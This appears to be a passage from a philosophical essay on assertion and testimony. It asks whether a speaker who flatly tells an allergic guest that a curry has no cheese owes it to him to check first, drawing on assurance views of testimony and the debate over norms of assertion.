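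Marsili uses these questions to separate assertions from guesses. If someone guesses that Luca kissed Mara last night, it is reasonable to ask the speaker why he thinks so. But if asked "Is that true?", he can answer that he has no idea and was only guessing. Someone who asserted it can't answer this way. Marsili calls this obligation to answer "discursive responsibility" and distinguishes it from "accountability", which is liability to criticism if the claim is false. He thinks that asserting involves both, and that writers on commitment have often treated them as the same thing.

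A speaker may try to refuse the responsibility to justify her claim. Rudy Hiller imagines an employee who tells a colleague that the firm is about to cut jobs, but apologises and says she won't go into it any further. He argues that she cannot have undertaken to justify her claim, just as a man who says "I promise to do it, but only if I feel like it" has promised nothing. Shapiro replies that the cases differ because a promiser has to present himself as intending to do the thing, and the second half of the man's sentence undoes this. An asserter has the responsibility whether or not she admits it, and Brandom allows for "bare assertions" whose speakers disown it, provided most speakers do not.

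Shapiro's reply seems right, but it doesn't explain why the employee's colleague would start looking for another job. By saying she won't say more, the employee suggests that there is more she could say. She has declined to answer challenges, and may not want him to mention her name to anyone, but she still presents herself as someone who knows.

### Presenting oneself as well placed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises five of the rules for assertion that John Searle first published in 1969. The content can be any proposition. The speaker must believe it and have evidence or other reasons for its truth, and it must not be obvious to both parties that the listener already knows it. The remaining rule, which Searle thinks makes the act an assertion, is that the act counts as an undertaking that the proposition represents an actual state of affairs.

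A speaker who has no evidence still makes an assertion on this account, though a defective one. She also implies that she has evidence, because a speaker implies that the rules about evidence and obviousness are met. (The encyclopedia calls it odd that, for the same reason, anyone who asserts something would imply that it is not obvious.) A host who had no idea what was in her freezer would break the evidence rule. It is less clear that a host who remembers buying the curry for a vegan dinner would break it, because her memory is evidence, and Searle's rule does not specify how much she needs.

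Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, compares asserting a claim with speculating that it is true. Both acts present the claim as true, in the sense that the speaker is right only if it is. But only someone who asserts it represents herself as meeting a substantial standard of evidence, so people can criticise her as an asserter for lacking good grounds even when they would not object to a speculation. Philosophers dispute whether the standard is knowledge or something less.

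Goldberg's main example is a speaker with such high standards that her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A listener who knows her record can sensibly believe what she speculates, and Goldberg argues that her speculation is then testimony for him, although she has claimed no authority. The careless host, by contrast, claims an authority she doesn't have. The listener in Goldberg's example has to know the speaker's record before he can rely on her, and Goldberg suggests that the further a statement falls short of assertion, the more of this work the listener has to do. If so, a flat assertion is useful partly because it saves the listener that work, and a guest who hears one may reasonably decide not to look at the box.

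In his 2015 book *Assertion*, Goldberg uses the standard to explain why people are ordinarily entitled to believe what others tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account requires that the standard be demanding enough to support the listener's belief, that the speaker and listener both know it applies, and that the speaker authorise the listener to refer challenges back to her.

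Goldberg thinks the standard comes first and explains the commitments. Shapiro doubts this, because it requires a notion of correct assertion that does not depend on the commitments. If the standard comes first, the host has already gone wrong as an asserter by the time she finishes her sentence. If the commitments come first, she has taken on commitments she may be unable to meet, but nobody has asked her to meet them yet.

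### Pagin's objection

Pagin accepts that asserting a claim commits the speaker to its truth, but he denies that committing oneself to a claim is enough to assert it. Suppose someone announces that she hereby commits herself to the truth of the claim that black swans exist. She is now committed to that claim, but she seems to have told people about her commitment rather than about swans. Her announcement could be accurate even if there were no black swans. If so, commitment alone does not define assertion.

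MacFarlane and Manuel García-Carpintero reply that she has asserted, in a roundabout way, that there are black swans. Marsili accepts that commitment is not enough and adds that the speaker must take on the commitment by explicitly presenting the claim as true. Boyd argues on Peirce's behalf that many speech acts involve taking responsibility for a proposition, and that they differ in which proposition the speaker takes responsibility for.

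Boyd also discusses a related case from MacFarlane. A lawyer signs a contract to defend her client's innocence against all challenges, then tells her family that he is guilty. She does not appear to have contradicted herself, because signing the contract was not asserting that he is innocent. MacFarlane suggests that the contract lacks the licence an assertion gives others to repeat the claim. Nobody could reasonably tell a friend that the man is innocent and give the lawyer's contract as grounds.

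Shapiro develops this into a reply to Pagin. He imagines a spokesperson who signs a contract to defend the claim that a rumour about a client is false. The contract also states that readers who wish to deny the rumour may cite the contract as their justification. Shapiro thinks this extra sentence arguably gives them nothing to cite, even where they could have relied on the spokesperson if she had asserted that the rumour was false. She can take on the job of defending a claim just by saying that she does, but she can't give other people grounds for the claim that way.

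This reply is useful beyond defining assertion. A host who says "You have my full authority to repeat that" is no better placed to know what is in the curry than she was before. Pagin's objection matters to anyone defining assertion, but it does not help a careless speaker, because she has made an assertion and Pagin agrees that people who make assertions commit themselves.

### Assertions on thin evidence

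A more serious difficulty is that people often assert things on very little evidence and nobody minds. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that a speaker may properly assert something she does not know, and sometimes even something she thinks is probably false. In one of their examples, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 coworkers have bought one each. When Lucy asks Jill who she thinks will win, Jill replies, "It'll be Claire. She bought 500 tickets!" Her reply sounds fine, although Claire has only a one-in-four chance of winning.

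They also imagine a gala to which 98 people have accepted invitations. If each guest independently has a 1% chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them come is

0.99⁹⁸ ≈ 0.37.

Yet "Ninety-eight" is a natural answer to the question of how many guests there will be. Their most extreme case is a quiz show contestant who says that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. The presenter tells her that she will have to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.)

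They hold that the basic rule of assertion is to say what you believe, and that believing something can take very little evidence. People weigh accuracy against informativeness, so a definite answer may be worth giving even when it is quite likely to be wrong. If this is right, the host who asserts that there is no cheese in the curry may be presenting herself only as believing it.

One reply is that these speakers are guessing or predicting. Mandelkern and Dorst associate this reply with Benton and van Elswyk, who defend the stronger view of assertion. The examples give it some support. The presenter has just told the contestant to guess, and Lucy asked who Jill *thinks* will win, so in each case everyone already knows that the answer rests on little evidence. The contestant could say "My guess is 1760" at least as naturally. Jill would also have to back down quickly if a coworker asked,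 "Do you really know that?"

Mandelkern and Dorst answer that people can push back against almost any statement. If Miriam says that her car is parked around the block, someone can ask whether it might have been towed, but that does not show she should have kept quiet. They also ask how to tell assertions from guesses without appealing to the standards each must meet. If a statement counts as an assertion only when it must meet a high standard, then the claim that assertions must meet a high standard is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

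This is a reasonable demand, and Marsili's test does not satisfy it, since it depends on which questions a speaker is expected to answer. But we can judge the host's case without settling how to define "assertion". Mandelkern and Dorst think that the standards vary with context and are low in conversations about the future, because everyone knows that little about it is certain. The host can be much more certain about what is in a curry by reading the box on the counter. A guest who asks what is in it, and is told flatly, "There is no cheese in this curry," has good reason to think that the host is doing more than a quiz show contestant does.

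Herman Cappelen doubts that assertion is a single kind of act with its own standard. In *Against Assertion* (2011), he argues that people say things, and that what others may expect of them varies with the setting. Mandelkern and Dorst disagree, because sentences like "It's raining but I don't know it" sound wrong whether the speaker is guessing, predicting or stating a fact, which suggests that these acts have something in common.

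If Cappelen is right, nobody puts her authority behind a claim merely by asserting it, and no duty to investigate could apply to assertions as such. A speaker who lets her listeners think she is well placed to know could still have a duty to investigate. That duty would be untidier, because we would have to ask in each setting what the listeners were entitled to think. But Saul's contrast between a health official at a press conference and a bartender chatting with a friend suggests that we have to ask this anyway.

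### Guarantees and inquiry

Philosophers often compare asserting with giving a guarantee, but people can give guarantees without checking anything first, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that a speaker has to check her claim. A shopkeeper who offers a refund on any kettle that breaks within a year doesn't have to test his kettles. He can estimate how many will break and raise the price a little to cover the refunds, and a customer who gets her money back has received exactly what he offered. Similarly, the host could say, "If there's cheese in it, I'll pay your hospital bill." She would then have accepted more liability than Peirce asks of anyone, and she could honour it without looking at the box.

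Liability does give people a motive to check. Suppose a speaker thinks that her claim has a probability *q* of being false, that there is a probability *d* of anyone holding her to account if it is, and that this would cost her *L*. If checking would remove the risk of error at a cost of *c*, it is worth her while to check when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a visitor asks a man in the street the way to the station. He thinks there is one chance in five that he has it wrong, and he could check on his phone. But she will be on the other side of town before she discovers any mistake, and he will never see her again. Since *d* is close to zero, it isn't worth his while to check. If she misses her train, that doesn't count in the calculation unless it also harms him. Yet he surely owes her a look at the map, or at least an admission that he isn't sure.

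Assertion may differ from the shopkeeper's guarantee because speakers can plead excuses. Peirce makes the speaker liable "unless he has a definite and sufficient excuse", and a host who read a misprinted label has one, while a host who never looked does not. This is a fair description of how people blame each other, and it fits Pruss's distinction between culpable and innocent promise-breakers. But reading the label excuses the host only because we already think she should have read it. The shopkeeper's guarantee allows no excuses, so he has to pay whether or not he tested the kettle. The demand for inquiry therefore comes from the standard we use for excuses, and liability does not explain why we use that standard.

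Liability is also indirectly connected to inquiry. Shapiro notes that people generally would not risk a penalty for being wrong unless they had good reason to believe what they were saying. A guest can therefore treat the host's willingness to take the blame as a sign that she knows. The sign is misleading if she is overconfident or doesn't much care what people think of her. In that case, if she has done anything wrong, it is letting him think she was better placed to know than she was.

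The responsibility to answer challenges does not require earlier inquiry either. On Brandom's account, the host can wait until the guest asks how she knows, and then either read the label or take her statement back. Shapiro notes that someone who habitually asserts things lightly and retracts them may lose her authority with other people, but this penalty also comes later and does not protect a guest who has already eaten the curry.

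Licensing others to rely on a claim comes closer to requiring inquiry, because they can use the licence straight away. For "she told me" to be a good answer when the guest's sister asks, the host must have had her grounds when she told him. But Shapiro denies that Brandom has any rule against asserting things without sufficient warrant. On his reading, if the host lacks grounds, the guest gains nothing by deferring to her. Like a cheque drawn on an empty account, such a licence is worthless, but that alone does not explain what was wrong with issuing it. Issuing it was wrong because it looked just like a good one.

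Presenting oneself as well placed to know does support inquiry beforehand, because it concerns the speaker's position at the time she speaks. For the guest with the allergy, the argument goes like this:

1. By flatly telling him that there is no cheese in the curry, the host presents herself as well enough placed for him to rely on her.
2. Her memory of a shopping trip does not put her in that position, and reading the label would.
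3. She should not present herself as better placed than she is when she could easily notice the difference.
4. So she should not flatly tell him that there is no cheese unless she has read the label or found out in some other way.

Even if she paid his hospital bill, she would still have lacked good grounds for what she said when she said it. The same is true if she guessed right. If the curry turns out to contain no cheese, she never becomes liable for anything, but she still gave him a false idea of how much she knew. This fits Clifford's judgment that the agitators would have been just as guilty if their accusations had turned out to be true.

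The argument requires only that the host be in a good position, however she got there, so a host who cooked the curry herself can speak without looking anything up.

The third premise is a moral claim that doesn't follow from any definition of assertion. Searle and Goldberg can explain what the careless host implied about herself, but someone could accept their accounts and still ask why she shouldn't imply it. The obvious answer is that the guest will act on it. The premise also leaves room for a host who sincerely thinks her memory is good enough. She has to be able to notice that it isn't, which she can usually do by asking herself how she would feel about eating the curry if she had the allergy.

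## How does speech invite trust, and what does the speaker then owe?

A guest who hears "There is no cheese in this curry" will probably start eating. He takes the host's word for it, as she meant him to, and Austin thought this made her answerable for what she said. In "Other Minds", Austin compares saying "I know" with promising. If a woman promises her brother a lift to the airport, he can rely on it and promise his friend a seat in the car. Similarly, Austin thought, when she says she knows something, her brother is entitled to say that he knows it too, at second hand. That entitlement comes from her, so if she spoke carelessly, she may be responsible for any trouble he gets into as a result.

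Hinchman thinks this describes how people ordinarily treat each other but is hard to defend. The guest doesn't know why the host believes the curry contains no cheese. If he believes her only because he thinks hosts generally know what they are serving, he is relying on his own opinion about hosts, and it is unclear why she should answer for that. She would have caused his trouble only as a stopped clock causes someone to miss a train. Hinchman sets out to show that a speaker can be responsible for a listener's belief in a stronger sense.

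### Words as evidence

The difficulty arises if the guest treats the host's statement as a piece of evidence, like a smell of cheese from the pan. Angus Ross argued in 1986 that speakers do not offer their words in this way. *Why Take Our Word For It?* (Maitra and Nolan 2008) quotes him as saying that "saying something is a deliberate act under the speaker's conscious control", whereas dark clouds gather before rain whether or not anyone wants them to. The host could just as easily say that there is cheese in the curry. While she is choosing her words, she can hardly regard them as a symptom of what is in the pan. She is giving the guest her word, which for Ross means taking responsibility for its truth.

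Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, develops Ross's idea. People usually lose confidence in evidence when they learn that someone planted it. If the guest found an empty dairy-free carton in the kitchen bin, then learned that the host had put it there for him to find, he would wonder about her motives. But speakers always produce their statements for someone to find. If statements were evidence, Moran argues, we would need to explain why they were any better than doctored evidence.

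Graham (2020), reviewing Moran's later book on the subject, replies that people can produce evidence deliberately for someone else's benefit. A host who leaves the box on the counter so that her guest can read the label gives him excellent evidence. Graham seems right, so being deliberate doesn't by itself stop speech from being evidence. But it does mean that the guest needs some view of the host, as well as of the curry, before he can learn anything from what she says.

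### An invitation to trust

Ross, Moran and Hinchman all hold assurance views, on which a speaker gives the listener a reason to believe by giving her word, and not only by supplying evidence. Hinchman begins with a man who looks as if he needs to know the time. A woman tells him that it is noon, but he slights her by not taking this as any reason to believe it. If he had overheard her telling someone else that it was noon and had not taken that as a reason either, he would not necessarily have slighted anyone. Hinchman thinks the woman is slighted because she invited the man to trust her and he refused. She would have no cause to feel slighted if he distrusted only her watch, because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post, or only the person she got the time from.

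Hinchman turns this into a definition. A speaker S sincerely tells a listener A that p if and only if:

1. S asserts p.
2. S intends A to gain an entitlement to believe p, and to gain it simply by recognising that she intends this.
3. A recognises her intention.

An entitlement here is whatever makes it reasonable for A to believe p. Hinchman calls it prima facie because further information can defeat it. The second condition marks the familiar difference between showing and telling, though it sounds circular. If the woman held out her watch, the man could read the time from it without caring what she intended, but when she tells him it is noon, he has to understand that she is offering him her word.

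The telling can go wrong in several ways. If the man doesn't hear her, it misfires, in Austin's term, and she has not told him anything. If he understands her but doesn't trust her, she has told him, but he has not accepted the entitlement she offered. He could even trust her and still not believe her, as in Hinchman's example of a listener who trusts a speaker to report the weather accurately but knows that the "window" she is looking through is a very realistic painting.

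Austin used "abuse" for cases in which the act is performed but someone fails to do his part. A listener abuses a telling if he treats it like a remark he merely overheard. A speaker abuses it if she cannot or will not give her reasons when challenged, and the listener can then accuse her of culpably misleading him. Her reasons may be brief, and if she told him that it was raining, "I just looked" is usually enough.

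People sometimes speak indirectly to avoid this burden. In Hinchman's example, Stephen is travelling home with Anna from a visit to her parents and wants her to see that she was cruel to her mother. He knows that telling her so will start a row, so he murmurs, as if to himself, that some of those remarks did seem a bit cruel. If it works, Anna treats the murmur as evidence of what he thinks, but he has not given her the right to demand that he justify it.

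Hinchman thinks a listener can reasonably trust a speaker without first collecting evidence that she is reliable. He compares this to trusting one's memory. Someone who remembers eating cereal for breakfast can reasonably believe he did without first checking his memory, as long as it is in fact reliable about such things. But he must be ready to stop trusting it if he finds signs that it isn't. Similarly, trusting a speaker is unreasonable if she is unreliable on the subject, or if there is good evidence of her unreliability that the listener ought to have. Her statement can itself be such evidence. For example, if a colleague flatly announces what consciousness is, she shows that she doesn't know how hard the question is.

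### What the listener needs

In a later chapter, *Assertion and Testimony*, Hinchman considers what the speaker takes responsibility for. He imagines someone who dislikes nuts, looks over a bowl of snacks, concludes that it contains none, and takes a handful. A friend asks him whether there are nuts in the bowl. He is about to say no when he remembers her nut allergy, and he says "I can't say" instead. He still believes that there are no nuts, because his evidence is good enough for him to believe it, but he doesn't tell her so because it isn't good enough for her.

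Hinchman then reverses the roles. The person with the allergy has examined the bowl, and her friend, who merely dislikes nuts, asks about it. She can properly tell him that it contains no nuts, although she doesn't believe this firmly enough to eat from it herself. Hinchman denies that she is being insincere. This is harder to accept, because most people who saw her refuse the bowl would want to know why she had told them it contained no nuts. But it follows from his view, which is that a speaker should judge whether her evidence is good enough by what the listener needs.

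He calls this the Custodial Model of testimony. He contrasts it with a Command Model, on which a speaker's word replaces the listener's own reasons, as an officer's order replaces a soldier's. On the Custodial Model, the speaker presents herself as looking after the listener's need to believe what is true and his need to keep asking until he has enough evidence for someone in his position. How much is enough depends on what he stands to lose.

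In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel discusses Henrik, who wonders whether some leftovers are still edible, and Serena, who thinks they are. If Henrik had a machine that could read Serena's beliefs, he would learn what she thought, but her standards might not be his, since he may have just had food poisoning. If she tells him the leftovers are edible, she can take his standards into account. In *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), Norma, who forms her beliefs very carefully, has enough evidence to believe that it will not rain, but she does not think she has enough to assert it to Bob, given what he stands to lose by relying on her.

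These cases go well beyond Austin's warning against saying "I know" lightly. The man with the snacks was not speaking lightly, but he would have wronged his friend if he had answered her as he would have answered himself. The cases also give the host with the curry a reason to ask her guest about allergies before answering.

Hinchman's definition of telling seems to require listeners to form beliefs about what the speaker intends them to believe. Nick Leonard's objection to assurance views is that young children cannot do this, though people plainly tell them things. Hinchman replies that a child can respond to a speaker's authority before he can understand her intentions, and that he learns to understand them partly because adults speak to him as if he already could. Hinchman compares this to playing chess with a child who barely grasps what it is to win. If Hinchman is right, a child has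 to trust speakers before he is good at noticing when he shouldn't, which seems a reason for adults to take more care over what they tell him.

### Moran's background conditions

Moran puts more weight on the difference between believing a statement and believing a person. The guest believes a statement if he reads a label and concludes that the curry is safe. If he believes the host, he accepts her assurance, which gives him a right to complain if she is wrong.

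In *The Assurance View of Testimony* (2010), Schmitt finds two stages in Moran's account. The speaker first makes her words a reason to believe by assuring the listener that they are true. Whether they are a good reason depends on background conditions, including her sincerity and whether she has "discharged [her] epistemic responsibilities" for the belief. Moran thinks the assurance has to come first because nobody can assess an utterance without knowing what the speaker is doing with it. Someone who overhears "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain" has no reason to ask how much the speaker knows about Spanish weather until he knows that she is making a claim and not practising her vowels.

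The background conditions matter for careless speakers. The host who never picked up the box is sincere, but she has arguably not met her responsibilities, so on Moran's account she has given her guest a bad reason. Graham finds two senses of sincerity in Moran's book, and the host is sincere only in the usual sense of believing what she says, not in the sense of really having the justification she presents herself as having.

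Moran also requires both parties to assume that the speaker has the relevant knowledge and is reliable. The guest usually cannot check this before he eats, so he has to leave it to the host, who can find out whether it is true.

### The eavesdropper and the unreliable speaker

Jennifer Lackey tests the assurance view with a case that Schmitt quotes. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Neither knows that Earl is eavesdropping. What Ben says is true, and he has excellent grounds for it. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben, and both believe him. If Ben's assurance gave Kate a special reason to believe him, she would have better grounds than Earl, who received no assurance, but their grounds seem equally good.

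Defenders of the assurance view can point out that Kate could resent Ben if he were unreliable, and that Ben could feel slighted if she didn't believe him. Lackey answers that Earl could resent Ben too. Schmitt agrees with the defenders that Kate would have a special complaint, because Ben made her an offer and she accepted it. But he denies that this gives her any better reason to think that the boss is having an affair. Both claims seem correct, so a person can have more right to complain about a statement than someone else does without having more reason to believe it.

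The assurance also seems worthless if the speaker is unreliable. A host who has no idea what is in her freezer can still assure her guest about its contents. If defenders of the assurance view accept that this would give him no good reason to believe her, they must also require the speaker to be competent and sincere. But then, Lackey argues, his reason to believe her comes entirely from her competence and sincerity. Miranda Fricker, who defends a version of the view in *Group Testimony?*, agrees that assurances don't help a listener who doubts the speaker. She imagines a dentist who starts up his drill and then pauses to say that he really is qualified.

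Schmitt also argues that an invitation to trust gives people the wrong sort of reason for belief. Suppose the guest has accepted the host's invitation to trust her, and someone then credibly threatens to break his arm if he does. The threat would outweigh any reason he had to do as he had agreed, just as a similar threat would outweigh his reason to come to dinner after accepting a dinner invitation. But the threat has nothing to do with whether there is cheese in the curry, so it cannot weaken his reasons for believing there is none. Schmitt concludes that accepting her invitation to trust gave him a practical reason.

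He then considers whether the speaker's offer to take responsibility could give the listener a better reason to believe her. She cannot be offering to have checked her claim on condition that he accepts her word, because by the time she makes the offer, she has either checked it or not. She can offer only to face the consequences if she is found to have been careless. Schmitt says that this gives the listener no more reason to believe her than if she had chosen her claim by flipping a coin and made the same offer.

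This also weakens Austin's comparison with promising. A man who thoughtlessly promises to weed a neighbour's garden still has to weed it, and the neighbour has as good a reason to hold him to it as if he had thought it over. But on Moran's account, a thoughtless assurance gives the listener no good reason to believe it. Schmitt uses this difference to argue against the assurance view.

### What the defenders can keep

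Fricker accepts that Kate's and Earl's grounds may be equally strong, but argues that they differ in kind. Her example is a neighbour who has agreed to feed a cat while its owner is on holiday. If the neighbour lets the cat go hungry, she betrays the owner, who trusted her and whose trust was one of her reasons to feed it. The owner's friend, who merely expected her to look after the cat, would also be let down but could not complain of betrayal. Fricker thinks Kate trusts Ben as the owner trusts the neighbour, and Earl trusts him as the friend does. She holds that when a speaker deserves the kind of trust the owner has, her commitment to the listener gives him a further reason to believe her, though he could have believed her without it.

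Moran's view may not need Kate to have a different reason from Earl's. On Graham's reading, Moran thinks that only Kate gets the right to complain, but that both she and Earl can rely on her having it. Graham compares this to a speed limit, which only the police can enforce, although other drivers can also expect people to slow down because of it. This answers the objection about Earl, but it makes assurance look a lot like evidence, since Kate and Earl are both relying on how people usually behave when others can hold them to account.

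Nickel's survey describes an argument he calls dependence-responsiveness. Speakers who know they may have to defend their grounds try to say only what they can justify, and listeners who realise this have another reason to believe them. Schmitt accepts that giving assurances makes people more cautious but denies that this supports the assurance view.

But listeners gain this additional reason only if most speakers take care. A host who gives her word as confidently as anyone, without looking at the box, benefits from other people's caution. Her guest has a sensible reason to believe her, because most hosts who speak like that have some idea what is in the food, and her confidence misleads him into thinking that she does too.

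Philosophers also disagree about whether overhearers have the right to complain. According to Nickel, Benjamin McMyler limits the right to refer challenges back to a speaker to the people she was addressing, whereas Krista Lawlor extends it to bystanders. Nickel cites experimental evidence from John Turri that people do not ordinarily think bystanders have this right, and suggests that privacy might explain why. Earl can hardly walk into Ben's office and demand to know how Ben found out about the affair, but perhaps only because Earl shouldn't have been listening.

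Faulkner (2021), in *The Presumption of Assurance*, accepts that something else must explain why assurance gives anyone a reason to believe, and argues that trust does. Nickel is more doubtful that assurance can provide knowledge where the standards are high. He discusses Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who was found in 2011 to have based much of his work on fraudulent data. Stapel was a dean with a long publication record, and colleagues had believed him without making the checks that would have exposed him. Nickel suggests that they may have been morally entitled to take his word, but that this fell well short of ensuring that they knew anything.

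### From an invitation to a duty of care

Nickel's example separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The epistemic claim is that a speaker who gives her word gives the listener a reason to believe her that is not evidence. The moral claim is that a speaker who invites someone to rely on her word should take reasonable care to make sure it is reliable. Stapel's colleagues had a serious complaint against him whether or not the epistemic claim is true. They would have had a milder complaint if he had believed in his data but never checked whether his assistants were recording it properly.

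A speaker can entitle a listener to believe her without having met her duty to him. Hinchman allows that a speaker whose own belief is unwarranted can still entitle a listener to believe her, provided she is reliable. Suppose a host never reads labels but guesses ingredients reliably without realizing it. On Hinchman's version of the assurance view, when she tells a guest what is in a dish, she can give him all he needs to believe her reasonably. She has still been careless with him, because as far as she knew, she was only guessing.

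The moral claim doesn't depend on the epistemic one either. Suppose a host pulls out a chair for her guest, inviting him to sit. Her gesture doesn't make the chair any stronger, and philosophers could argue about whether it gives him a new reason to think the legs are sound. But if someone dropped the chair last week and she hasn't looked at it since, she owes it to him to check it before offering it, because he will be sitting on it at her invitation.

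Schmitt's criticism arguably makes the moral claim more pressing. He grants that an invitation to trust can give people practical reasons to accept it, since they want to get on with each other. If the invitation gives them no better grounds for belief, a careless speaker is pushing them to rely on something that may be false. The slight that Hinchman describes can also discourage them from checking. A guest who has just heard "There is no cheese in this curry" may feel awkward about asking to see the box, because it would look as if he didn't trust his host. She has made it harder for him to check, so she has more reason to check the box herself.

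The guest had ordinary evidence that the host knew, because hosts often do and she sounded sure. So he wasn't foolish to rely on her assurance, even if it was worthless, unless he knew she was guessing. If he has a deadly allergy, perhaps he should have asked to see the box anyway, and Hinchman holds that people who trust a speaker remain answerable for whether their trust is reasonable. But even if the guest was careless, that doesn't excuse the host for not looking at the box herself.

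Fricker says that a person who answers a question must first pause and ask herself whether the answer is true. Her example of a breach of trust is Immanuel Kant telling a neighbour the time from a watch he knows to be unreliable, without warning her. He did check the time, but he knew the check wasn't good enough. Hinchman writes that a speaker takes some responsibility for the listener's trust by "certifying its status as reasonable". She can't do this honestly unless she has some idea of what he will use her answer for and whether her grounds are good enough for that.

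Meeting the duty to investigate often takes no time. Someone who has just looked out of the window can tell a neighbour that it is raining. But the duty comes from the reliance a speaker invites, so it begins before she speaks, whereas Austin's "trouble" comes afterwards, if at all.

The duty probably also extends beyond the people a speaker addresses. Stephen can avoid telling Anna that she was cruel, but he wants her to believe it because he said it, so he should be as fair to her as if he had told her. Fricker discusses a news service that collects other organisations' reports and, in her view, does not itself tell its readers anything. Its readers still rely on it to take care, so if it carelessly runs last week's news as this week's, she thinks it has let them down, though not betrayed them.

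Hinchman compares a speaker who is vague about whom she is addressing to someone who puts up party invitations on her block, meant only for her neighbours, and finds people from other streets at the door. She could say that she never invited them, but she would have to take responsibility for leading them to think she had. Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether a speaker assumed responsibility to someone who relied on what she said. It seems to matter whether she could have expected him to rely on it. Ben had no idea that Earl was behind the door, so he can fairly tell Earl that he wasn't speaking to him. The dinner host can't say that to a second guest who is sitting across the table with his plate held out, because the host could have expected that guest to rely on what was said.

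## Do the proposed rules of assertion already require inquiry?

Perhaps the host has to read the label simply because the rules of assertion require it. Timothy Williamson, who started the current debate about those rules in 1996, proposed that assertion has a single rule of its own, with the form "One must: assert *p* only if *p* has *C*." Philosophers have argued ever since about what *C* is. The main proposals are:

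- the belief norm: assert only what you believe;
- the justification norm: assert only what you are justified in believing;
- the truth norm: assert only what is true;
- the knowledge norm: assert only what you know.

Williamson defends the knowledge norm, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains as a condition on a speaker's authority. Someone who asserts what she doesn't know is like someone who gives an order without the authority to give it. Williamson allows that assertions are also subject to standards that apply to other actions, such as politeness. So even if the norm of assertion requires no inquiry, a speaker may still do wrong by not inquiring.

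### The arguments for each norm

The belief norm forbids lying, and few people object to that. But Augustine noticed that a man who says what he believes may be at fault without lying, for instance if he "thinks he knows what he knows not". The belief norm allows someone who believes something on a hunch to state it as a fact. Its defenders reply that belief has rules too. If people should believe only what they know, then someone who asserts a hunch has already gone wrong by believing it.

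The justification norm directly rules out asserting hunches, and it plausibly allows reasonable claims that turn out to be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has owned a cat for years tells a friend, "I have a cat at home," not knowing that thieves have just taken it. This seems the right thing to have said, though it was false. The truth norm counts it as improper, and would have allowed the speaker to say "I have no cat," even though that would have been an attempt to lie.

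Jennifer Lackey's "selfless assertions" also favour the justification norm. Stella, a teacher, is a committed creationist who recognises that the evidence for evolution is much stronger. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, and the belief and knowledge norms both forbid her to say it. Yet it seems to be what she ought to tell them.

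The main argument against the justification norm is that a false claim can satisfy it as long as the speaker had good reasons. If two people make equally careful statements and only one is true, the false one still seems defective in some way. This is also the best argument for the truth norm. One reply is that assertions aim at truth, so a false assertion fails to achieve its aim without breaking a rule, as an archer can miss the target without cheating.

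Defenders of the knowledge norm rely mainly on how people talk. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and someone tells a ticket-holder, "Your ticket did not win," based only on the odds. This seems improper, although the chance of error is one in a million. The knowledge norm explains why, since the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost.

The knowledge norm also explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds wrong, although it could easily be true. To know the whole sentence, a speaker would have to know both halves. But if she knew the second half, it would be true, so she would not know the first. Nobody can know the sentence, so under the knowledge norm nobody may assert it.

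The third argument is that "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion. In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri (2016) describes announcing, on a drive to the hospital, that the family would be there in ten minutes. His two-year-old daughter asked, "Daddy, how you know that?" and he had no good answer. He adds that people decline to answer questions by saying "I don't know", even when the question wasn't about what they know, and that they use "I can't say" to mean the same thing.

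None of this is decisive. "Are you sure?" is also a fair response to an assertion, and by the same reasoning it would show that speakers must be certain. Igor Douven, who defends a version of the justification norm, thinks that "How do you know?" is just the usual way to ask for someone's reasons, because people with good reasons usually do know. Ernest Sosa points out that it sounds equally odd to assert something while admitting that one doesn't know whether one knows it. The knowledge norm doesn't explain this, because a person might know something without knowing that she knows it.

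The knowledge norm also has difficulty with the case of the stolen cat. Keith DeRose answers that an assertion is proper in a primary sense if the speaker actually follows the rule, and in a secondary sense if she reasonably thinks she is following it. On this view, the cat owner broke the rule but reasonably thought he was following it, so nobody should blame him. Critics object that if reasonably thinking you know is enough to make an assertion acceptable, the rule should simply require that.

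### What the norms leave out

All four norms concern a speaker's relation to her claim at the moment she makes it. The host satisfies the belief norm if she believes that there is no cheese, and the truth norm if there is none, whatever she did beforehand. The same is largely true of justification on the evidentialist account that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend, where a belief is justified if it fits the evidence a person has at the time. Two people with the same evidence are then equally justified, however they got it.

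Knowledge depends a little more on the past. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is, even if the clock happens to be right. But that is because the clock has stopped, and someone who idly glances at a working clock does know the time. People can even come to know something while trying not to find it out. Matheson's *Robust Justification* describes Sally, a Bears fan who disables her phone and avoids television and radio so that she can watch a recorded game without knowing the result. Her friend Suzy spitefully tells her the score. Sally now knows it and could properly tell someone else.

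The knowledge norm gives people a reason to inquire when they have no other way of knowing, but it doesn't require them to have inquired. This is true even of the lottery, where the obvious way to find out whether a ticket lost is to look up the winning number. If a neighbour shouts the number over the fence, the speaker can say that the ticket lost without looking anything up.

A harder case is one in which a speaker's evidence is good only because she avoided looking further. In one of Matheson's examples, a researcher gets an email from Emma, a capable former colleague, with the subject line "Devastating Objection to your Current Research Project". He deletes it unread so that he can go on believing his theory. Matheson argues that deleting the email doesn't preserve his justification, even by an evidentialist's standards. The researcher knows that a good judge thinks there is strong evidence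 against his theory, and knowing this gives him evidence against it. So he is no longer justified in believing the theory, and the justification norm forbids him to assert it as he did before.

This reply depends on his having seen the subject line. Suppose a host has read the label on her curry, and it lists no dairy. Months ago she set her email to delete the supermarket's recall notices because she finds returning food a nuisance. The supermarket has just recalled some of these curries because a factory put them in the wrong boxes. Her own curry is in the right box, but if she had seen the notice, she could not reasonably have trusted the label. She tells her guest that the curry contains no cheese. This is true, she believes it, and all her evidence supports it.

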